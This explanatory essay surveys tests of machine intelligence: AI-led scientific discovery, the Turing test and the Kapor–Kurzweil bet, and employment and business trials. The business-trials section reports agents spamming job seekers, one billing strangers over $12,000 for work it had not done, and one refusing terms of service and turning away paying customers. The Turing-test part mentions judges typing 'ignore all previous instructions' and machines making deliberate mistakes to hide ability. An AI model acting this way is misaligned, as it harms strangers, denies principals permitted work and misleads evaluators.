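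The newest case, in chemistry, is an AI system paired with a robot laboratory, built by the start-up Molecule.one and Google. Сизов (2026) reported on it on 2 December in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*. In one month the system helped to choose a promising area of chemistry, planned experiments, ran them and analysed the results. The other projects left the choice of area mostly to people. However, this work would still have failed without human help.

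| System | Who chose the question | Grade | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | People | Automated | None apparent; the team's own manual checks |
| Eve with language models, 2026 | People chose yeast; the system chose questions within it | Semi-autonomous | None apparent |
| Claude, enzyme system | People chose the enzyme family | Semi-autonomous | Overlap with Copenhagen's work, in dispute |
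| Claude, protein binders | People | Semi-autonomous | Two outside laboratories tested the binders |
| Molecule.one and Google | People and the system | Semi-autonomous | None apparent |

None of these projects tested whether experts could tell the machine's work from a person's. The AI Scientist, a program that writes whole machine learning papers, came closer to such a test. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026) reports that one of its three submissions passed peer review at a conference workshop with a 70 percent acceptance rate. Three average submissions would get at most one acceptance about one time in five, so the result is consistent with ordinary workshop quality, which is far below the best human science. The program's common faults included naive ideas and inaccurate citations.

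### The prize for AlphaFold

In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The award was for the science behind the system, not for a discovery the system made, as Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* explains.

AlphaFold is a tool on Kitano's scale. Biologists had wanted to predict protein structures for decades, and the DeepMind team chose that problem, designed the network and decided how to test it. AlphaFold predicts a structure for whatever sequence someone gives it. It does not identify which proteins matter in a disease or run experiments to check its predictions. Its output was valuable enough to earn its makers a Nobel Prize, but it lacked the autonomy the challenge requires.

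### Obstacles in the prize itself

No AI system could receive the prize today, because only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible. The rule matters less because Kitano uses the prize as a symbol of the standard of discovery he has in mind. He suggests that the challenge will be practically met once the Nobel committee has to worry about whether a candidate is human. He gives Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, as an example of a major contributor whom nobody has met. But Nobel committees keep nominations secret for 50 years, so outsiders might not learn of such doubts until long after 2050.

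The wait between discovery and award is a bigger difficulty. Kitano discusses the work of Shinya Yamanaka, who published a way of turning adult cells back into stem cells in 2006 and won in 2012, and of three chemists who reported plastics that conduct electricity in 1977 and won in 2000. To win the 2050 prize, a machine would have to make its discovery by 2044 if the wait were six years, or by 2027 if it were 23.

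Somebody therefore has to judge whether a discovery is worthy without waiting for an award. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, looks for discoveries that are useful, have a large impact and make further understanding possible. A panel could apply these criteria to a machine's work, though impact takes years to appear. The organisers of the challenge have discussed how to fund a prize for AI scientists.

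Researchers also dispute whether a machine can be a discoverer at all, as RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted. On one view, discovery requires mental abilities that AI lacks, such as awareness of one's own thinking. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject this and argue that a discoverer is whoever successfully deals with a gap in knowledge. Critics cited in MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) object that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools, so it is misleading to present an AI as the discoverer. Kitano's challenge does not require settling this dispute, as long as everyone knows which steps people took.

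### One success, and an unknown number of failures

Like a video of a robot making coffee, a report of a single discovery shows that a machine succeeded once, but not how often machines succeed. Suppose 100 laboratories each give an AI system a year to find something new, and each system has a 3 percent chance of succeeding. On average, three laboratories announce a breakthrough and 97 publish nothing. If there are 30 announcements the following year, the count alone doesn't show whether the systems became ten times as likely to succeed or 1,000 laboratories tried.

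Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much humans contributed to a discovery. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories where robots work around the clock and students repair them remotely. Repairing a robot does not make a student the discoverer, but a student who restarts a failed run has judged that the failure was an equipment fault rather than a result, which is part of interpreting the experiment.

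In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) accepts that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but says the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "is still often anecdotal".

### Ten years or fifty?

In October 2025 King thought AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and was unsure only whether it would take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research laboratory FutureHouse, expected AI to make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". He thought the most promising areas were materials science and diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's.

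Others told Scientific American they doubted this. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University dismissed the idea of a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists as hype. He argued that AI systems learn about the world only through the data people give them, so they will struggle to ask new questions. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California thinks systems must first learn to evaluate and adjust their own reasoning. She expects a long wait if language models keep getting most of the attention.

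Much of this disagreement is about how much it matters to ask good questions. Kitano argues that scientists choose their questions carefully because time and money are short, and that a machine able to test nearly every possible hypothesis would need good judgement less, just as chess computers won by searching millions of moves. He concedes in the 2021 paper that science is harder than chess, because the possible hypotheses are unlimited, published data are often wrong, and experiments take time and money.

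Cost looks like the most serious of these. Zitnik points out that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing, while a biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that machines can produce new ideas, but weaker evidence that they will soon do as well in a laboratory. Robots should help. Kitano cites an analysis of 1,628 papers which found that commercially available robots could carry out 86 to 89 percent of the experimental protocols. But Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly, so a trial of a new treatment would still take years, and 2030 looks very early for a proven one.

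Kambhampati and Gil spoke before the results of 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. But *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy*, an October 2026 review, still calls full automation of discovery a distant goal. King himself said in September that for now autonomous AI will assist scientists rather than replace them.

### Counting discoveries

Nobody appears to publish a repeated measure of autonomous discovery. The closest is a test of 57 AI agents by Doug Downey and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, which Scientific American described in 2025. The agents completed individual research tasks about 70 percent of the time, but whole projects, from idea to final report, only about 1 percent. If a project had five independent steps, each with a 70 percent success rate, the agents would have finished 17 percent of projects. Either a project has about 13 such steps, or early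 mistakes cause later steps to fail.

Those results are over a year old, and current models would probably do much better. But an agent can finish a project without discovering anything. A more useful test would give every system the same budget and broad field, log every human instruction, and have an outside laboratory check a random sample of each system's claims. If the organisers repeated this every year and published the failures, readers could track the share of confirmed claims and the amount of human help over time.

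Without such a test, the challenge belongs to the class "no measured trend". It is still open, with 24 years left. A system has perhaps a 5 percent chance of making a discovery in 2027 that scientists later judge worthy of a Nobel Prize, with people choosing only the general field. The hazard is lower, probably under 1 percent, because scientists are very unlikely to establish the importance of such a discovery within the same year. Success by 2050 seems more likely than not, since that leaves time for slow experiments and for other scientists to assess a discovery's importance.

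## The Turing test before human judges, and a bet due in 2029

In the Turing test, which gave Kitano's challenge half its name, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then has to say which is the person. Language models can now pass short versions of the test. In 2002 two technologists bet $20,000 on a much longer version, which no machine appears to have attempted yet.

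### What Turing proposed

The mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950. He started from a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman, a real woman tries to help the judge, and the judge tries to work out which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that his criterion was whether the judge would be wrong as often as in the original game.

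Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Most judges would still identify a machine that only just met this forecast, but people often treat fooling 30 percent of judges as passing the test.

Turing didn't specify who the judges should be or how much they should know about machines, so there is no single Turing test. In some versions, the judge talks to only one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Over 1.5 million people played one of these versions in two-minute chats, and they correctly identified the bot in 60 percent of the games against one. The three-player version is usually harder for a machine, because the judge can compare it with a real person.

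### The 2025 experiment

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first convincing pass of the three-player version. The 126 students and 158 paid online participants took turns as judges and as the hidden human. Each judge chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the human. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge saw about four replies from each.

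A year later, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so these games used GPT-5. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. A score of 50 percent means the judges could not tell the machine from the human.

| System | Persona prompt | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
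|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | Not applicable | 23% | 17% |

The persona prompt told the model to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without the persona, the instructions still told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge, but GPT-4.5 scored only half as high. Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt does not invalidate the pass, since every program needs instructions and a model with none would admit to being an AI. This is reasonable, but the researchers, not the model, worked out what kind of person would be convincing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen accepts that the models may be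 worse at figuring this out for themselves.

Judges in the party game are unlikely to be wrong much more than half the time, so a machine that judges pick as the human at least half the time probably meets Turing's criterion. But nobody measured how often the party game's judges are wrong for comparison. GPT-4.5 also did what Turing had forecast for 2000, but 25 years late.

### Eugene Goostman and the Loebner Prize

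In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. According to The Daily Dot, it fooled 33 percent of the judges in five-minute chats, just above the 30 percent mark taken from Turing's forecast. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in his second language, which made its odd grammar and gaps in knowledge more plausible.

Few researchers accepted this as a pass. Critics saw the boy's age and poor English as a gimmick, and thought short chats with untrained judges were too easy a test. *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thought an untrained judge might be fooled, but that the constant evasions became obvious to anyone who understood how such programs work. The score was also weak, since two thirds of the judges were not fooled and even ELIZA, a very simple program that follows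 fixed rules, can come close to 33 percent. Jones and Bergen's online judges chose it as the human in 27 percent of the five-minute games.

GPT-4.5's persona also excused brief, informal replies. The difference is that judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three quarters of its games.

The Loebner Prize used a stricter standard than the Reading event. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, founded it in 1990 and promised $100,000 and a gold medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person. Later rules required the winner to handle sound and pictures as well as text. The annual contest gave a bronze medal to the most humanlike program but ended after 2019 without awarding the gold.

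### Longer and harder tests

Judges may do better with more time. Among online participants, LLaMa's score fell from 65 percent in the five-minute games to 56 percent in the 15-minute games, with the same prompt. That drop could be due to chance, but within the five-minute study, judges also did better against LLaMa in longer games.

The longest recent test took place in Finland in May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) set no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

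Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a real person in 23 of their assessments, and only 2 of those were correct. The model had also written its own persona prompt at the researchers' request, which partly answers Bergen's doubt.

This test was less demanding than its length suggests, because each participant was also answering someone else's questions and each judge asked only about five. The software told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length would not reveal which answer was the model's. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be from about one third to two thirds.

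Speech may be harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges of spoken dialogues were right 73 percent of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 short tests on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and estimating colours. As its title suggests, the gap between AI and humans had narrowed but not closed.

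### The terms of the bet

In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

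Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

- A committee of three picks the judges and the human contestants. Kapor and Kurzweil each have a seat or a representative, and the third member is neutral.
- In each trial, three judges question one computer and three people they do not know. Every interview is by text and lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours in total.
- All four contestants may invent a life story.
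- At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human.
- Each judge also ranks the contestants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The computer has to meet both of the last two conditions by the end of 2029.

### How to pass in 2025 and still lose the bet

The bet's two-hour interviews give a machine far more chances to make a mistake than a five-minute game does. Suppose each reply has a 1 percent chance of revealing the machine. In a five-minute game with four replies, it goes undetected 96 percent of the time. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain about 88 replies, and the machine would go undetected only 41 percent of the time. It would then fool at least two of the three judges in about 37 percent of trials.

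Even a computer that fools two judges can fail on the rankings, as in this invented trial:

| Contestant | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anna | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If each judge picks the lowest-ranked contestant as the machine, judges 1 and 2 both wrongly pick Carla. But the computer's median rank beats only Carla's, and it needed to equal or beat the median ranks of two people.

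Luck also affects the result. If the judges could not tell the contestants apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass a trial about 56 percent of the time. A session has at least three trials, and the rules do not set how many the computer must pass. With random rankings in three trials, it would have a 92 percent chance of success if one pass is enough, but only 18 percent if it needs all three. Taken literally, the rules seem to require just one pass, but the committee would be wise to settle this before anyone knows the results.

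### Where the two men stand

No session under these rules appears to have taken place by December 2026, and nobody seems to have announced one. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an early session but has to find the money for it. The rules also provide for a final session in 2029.

Kurzweil rejected the Goostman result in 2014, although accepting it would have helped him win the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. He was still confident in March 2025, when he told an audience in Barcelona that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029, according to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025).

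Kapor does not appear to have commented publicly on the bet recently. In 2002 he argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, which a computer could not convincingly imitate. An earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, provides some evidence for this. The model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

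Forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning the bet, according to an October 2025 copy of the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

### What human judges measure

Judges in these games rarely test intelligence in the usual sense. Jones and Bergen found that 61 percent of games included small talk, while only 12 percent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges were especially accurate when they decided that a partner was human because the partner did not know something.

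A more capable system may therefore have to hide what it can do. A judge who asks it to multiply two eight-digit numbers will become suspicious if it gives the right answer in a second. Turing foresaw this in 1950 and suggested that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Others would abandon imitation altogether, including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) reports his call for a replacement, and his money-making test is sometimes called a modern Turing test.

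Defenders of the test can reply that five minutes of small talk is a poor version of it. In two hours, a skilled judge could invent a card game, teach it to each contestant and play a few rounds. The judge could also return to a story from the first ten minutes and ask how someone in it felt. To pass, a machine would have to learn new rules, remember earlier conversation and reason about people's feelings, as well as sound like a person.

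This reply is convincing about what a long interview could test, but less convincing about whether experts would catch the machine. In Jones and Bergen's studies, people who knew more about language models did no better than anyone else. Some tactics seemed to work, including typing nonsense and telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Judges who had practised these with feedback might do much better, but nobody appears to have tested this over two hours.

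### A missing trial or a missing ability?

| Target | Declared | Age | Status in December 2026 | Progress class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a short three-player text test | 1950 | 75 years when met | Met in 2025 | Sudden jump |
| Win the Loebner gold medal | 1990 | 29 years when the contest ended | Ended unmet | No measured trend |
| Pass under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules | 2002 | 24 years | Open; apparently never attempted | Only a narrower form met |

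The published tests used models that are now well behind the best. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, but for the Turing test it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Current models can keep track of a task for far longer than two hours, so forgetting the start of an interview should no longer be a serious problem, though staying in character against three determined judges might be.

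A rehearsal of three trials would take 72 hours of judges' time and 54 hours of the human contestants' time. At $100 an hour, it would cost $12,600, less than the stake. The bet is therefore still open mainly because nobody has run the trial, though a trial could still show that AI can't yet pass.

A computer has perhaps a 5 percent chance of passing under these rules in 2027, since there will probably be no session. Kurzweil's chance of winning by the end of 2029 is perhaps 75 percent. That is a little below the Metaculus figure because even a perfect imitator could lose if the committee demands more than one successful trial.

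## Tests of general intelligence based on study, work and discovery

Kurzweil's bet tests only whether a machine can hold a long conversation. Other people have proposed tests of what a machine can accomplish, such as earning a degree, doing a job, building a business or making a discovery. No machine appears to have passed any of these tests by December 2026.

| Test | Declared | Age | What a machine must do | Status in December 2026 | Progress class |
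|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's robot student | 2012 | 14 years | Enrol at a university, take classes, earn a degree | Open | Only a narrower form met |
| Nilsson's employment test | 2005 | 21 years | Be able to do the jobs people do for pay | Open | Only a narrower form met |
| Suleyman's million dollars | 2023 | 3 years | Make $1 million online from $100,000 in a few months | Apparently open | No measured trend |
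| Hassabis's relativity test | By October 2026 | At least 2 months | Derive general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 | Apparently open | No measured trend |
| Marcus–Brundage wager | December 2024 | Almost 2 years | Do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open | No measured trend |

### A robot with a degree

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the robot student test in 2012. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) quotes his condition that a robot must enrol at a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. In a survey of the field, Goertzel calls an end point like this relatively straightforward to measure, but says measures of partial progress are more controversial.

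Passing examinations is the part of a degree that machines have managed. By 2024 Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* noted that language models could pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. In 2025 Gokul Puthumanaillam and Melkior Ornik of the University of Illinois gave ChatGPT all the assessed work from a course on aerospace control systems, including homework and programming projects. It earned a B. But one course is a small part of a degree, and people gave the model the questions and handed in its answers.

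Exam results also show less about a model's abilities than about a student's. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that exams are designed to distinguish between people, so they take basic features of human intelligence for granted. An examiner can assume that a student who solves hard integrals can also read a timetable and remember last week's lecture, but cannot assume either about a model.

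A model could also graduate without learning anything, because its training data probably included the textbook, whereas a student starts the course without knowing the material. A better test would teach the model a subject created after it was trained, such as a new language, and examine the model on that subject at the end of term.

No university appears to have enrolled a robot on these terms. Even if one did in January 2027, an ordinary three-year degree would take until about 2030, so the chance of a pass in 2027 is close to zero.

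### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, wanted to replace the Turing test with a requirement that AI programs be able to perform the jobs humans ordinarily perform. In a 2005 article, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Nilsson illustrated this with 22 jobs from an American employment database, including paralegal, dishwasher, marriage counsellor and roofer's helper. At least nine of the 22 plainly need a body, so software that did every office job perfectly would score at most 59 percent on this sample. The other jobs would need robots, which still struggle with physical tasks such as opening stiff kitchen drawers.

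Nilsson later relaxed the condition to require only that a job could be automated, whether or not any employer automates it. This was sensible, because some jobs will vanish for other reasons, as making buggy whips did. He didn't set the fraction of jobs needed to pass. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him as expecting "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay" to be automatable. He wanted general systems that could learn these jobs, not a special program for each one.

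MIRI suggested a vocational exam for every economically important job, with both a written test and a driving test for jobs that involve driving. Nobody appears to have run such exams across the economy. The nearest evidence comes from samples of paid work that can be done remotely.

In October 2025 Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human graders compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

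OpenAI's GDPval, from the month before, gave a very different impression. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of them, experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons, and OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December.

Part of the gap arises because researchers had done more of the preparation for GDPval. Its tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and took an expert about seven hours on average. The freelance projects averaged about 29 hours, and many required drawings or video that had to fit together. An older Carnegie Mellon experiment with agents staffing a simulated company fell between the two, with a best success rate of 24 percent, according to Tech.co's *A Fake Company Staffed Only With AI Agents Was a Total Disaster*.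 All these results are at least a year old, and current models would probably do much better on all three tests.

### Doing tasks and holding a job

The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job". A high score on sampled tasks doesn't settle this, because somebody has already chosen each task, written down what was wanted and attached the right documents. A paralegal has to notice, without being told, that a deadline is approaching or that a client's story has changed.

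A worker who does 1,000 tasks a year and gets 95 percent right still makes 50 mistakes. That may be acceptable for a proofreader who misses commas, but not for a financial examiner who misses a fraud. An average score doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes, or whether it would correct the mistake before anyone else did.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a test closer to a job. A judge designs several days of work for a machine or a skilled professional to do through an ordinary computer. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback during the work. This would test both learning and reliability, but the judge still chooses the work.

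The employment test could also understate AI's effect on employment. Davis observes that a new technology often transforms a process instead of copying what people did. A firm might use AI to eliminate half its paperwork and need fewer clerks, even though no machine did a clerk's job.

There is perhaps a 2 percent chance that machines will be able to do most paid jobs by the end of 2027. The chance is this low mainly because of manual jobs, and it would be much higher if the test covered only remote work.

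### Making a million dollars

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed telling an AI to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. In July 2023, Suleyman thought this might be as little as two years away, so his earliest date passed in July 2025.

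The wording leaves open whether the million is sales or profit. Selling $1 million of goods for slightly more than they cost is quite ordinary for a shop, while a profit of $1 million on $100,000 in a few months is rare for human sellers. A single success would also mean little, because it could be luck. A gambler making fair bets would turn $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten, and a retailer can get lucky with a passing fad.

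Trials with real money began on a much smaller scale. Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Andon Labs was also testing AI shopkeepers, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves".

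In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000 and human baristas. The agent arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor tables. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000. Some of the spending went on setting up, as at any new café, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon's staff suspected that the agent forgot old orders once they no longer fitted within the amount of text the model could consider at once.

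Other trials gave agents almost complete freedom. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes giving the model a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, and the model had $250.50 left. It made some legitimate improvements to the app, but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a larger trial in September, in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Again they earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts and spammed them. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and then billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. If the strangers had paid,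 Qwen would have made the most money in the trial, so Suleyman's condition needs to require that the money be earned honestly.

Models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. But the simulation supplies the business, whereas the agents in Bottleneck's trials had to find something that strangers wanted to buy, and failed.

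### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs tested this directly in a trial that began on 30 November 2026. Three models each invented and ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, a browser and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

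| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. The largest loss came from a Claude business that printed same-day funeral programmes, although it also took in the most money. Astra ranked first because it did so little. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and interpreted the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Ranking businesses by profit over three days rewards this inactivity, because an agent that did nothing would avoid any loss.

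Together the businesses spent about $3,570 and took in $826, or 23 cents for every dollar spent. Claude did better, at 41 cents. All its sales came from Google advertisements, and 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on one bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical human-run business. At 4 percent, with the same advertising and average sale, Claude would have nearly broken even, taking in about $1,640 against costs of $1,710.

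This supports Andon's view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, but extra sales would have brought some extra costs, and the accounts leave out the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck's September trial, that cost was about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else.

The trial is weaker evidence about Suleyman's test. Most people would also be losing money three days after starting a business, and his test allows a few months, a hundred times the capital, and a person to sign things. But it also requires a tenfold return, and no trial with real money has come close to even a small profit on these terms. The chance of a documented pass in 2027 is perhaps 10 percent if sales count, and 3 percent if the million must be profit.

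### Physics up to 1911

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed testing whether an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in October 2026.

The date is well chosen because most of the ideas and evidence needed already existed. Einstein had realised in 1907 that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and nobody could convincingly explain why. The remaining steps were to connect these and then find the equations.

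Hassabis does not appear to have published a pass mark, but the bending of starlight would make a good one. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the figure that general relativity gives. A model that only extended the 1911 argument would get the smaller figure, while one that had found the right equations should get both the larger figure and Mercury's 43 arcseconds.

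An ordinary language model can't take this test, because it has read hundreds of explanations of relativity. Developers would have to train a new one from scratch, and later knowledge can leak in at several points. A library may date a 1925 reprint by its first edition of 1905, so the new preface ends up in the training data. Developers often use examples written by a modern model to teach a new one to answer questions. Even if the model has learned nothing from after the cutoff, questioners can reveal the main idea by asking, for example, whether gravity might be a curvature of space.

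The developers can check for leaks of later text by asking the model about the First World War, but a model that can't answer might still have been trained on a paragraph of later physics. Stricter filtering also leaves less training data, so if the model failed, nobody would know whether it was unable to produce new ideas or had too little data.

Researchers have built models of roughly this kind for other purposes. In December 2025 a team including historians of economics at the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of small models trained on 80 billion tokens of dated text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Even the earliest cutoff is too late for Hassabis's purpose, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity in 1913. No model trained only on old texts appears to have derived the theory.

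New discoveries avoid most of these difficulties, since no book contains the answer. The proofs of 2026 are better evidence of originality in that respect, although Buckmaster's question about his drafts shows that leaks can still be a worry. But mathematicians had already stated the conjectures in those cases, whereas Einstein had to work out what the theory should say, and Hassabis wants to test that ability.

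The chance of a convincing pass in 2027 is perhaps 2 percent. It would require a large model that nobody appears to be building, and a success that sceptics could not attribute to a leak.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on ten tasks that Marcus had listed as signs of general intelligence. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The bet is fair if Brundage has about a 91 percent chance of winning.

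A panel that both men accept will have broad discretion to decide the outcome. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, even if nobody has yet used AI to do it. The suggested limit is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

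No judge has ruled on any task yet, so the statuses below are estimates.

| Task | Likely status in December 2026 | Can a panel judge the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers | Probably feasible | Partly; "know when to laugh" is loose |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably feasible | Yes |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Probably feasible | Yes; the standard is the New York Times |
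| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Close; fast action games are less certain | Partly; "almost any" is loose |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably feasible | Yes for the cases, less so for "persuasive" |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Uncertain | Yes in principle, but bugs can stay hidden |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Uncertain | Too loose |
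| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Uncertain | Too loose |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Open in laboratory science | Too loose |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Close; no known run of the agreed test | Yes |

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks. The three that are too loosely defined to judge are also the three hardest, so he needs AI to complete at least one of them even if it completes all the others. The bet may therefore depend on the taste of a few judges.

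The discovery task shows how much discretion judging panels have. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely as great an achievement as most work that wins a Nobel Prize, but a panel could decide that a mathematical proof isn't a scientific discovery. The task also requires "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge's weeks of work with Claude were probably too much. OpenAI's agents had less human help with Navier–Stokes, but the computing cost well over the suggested limit.

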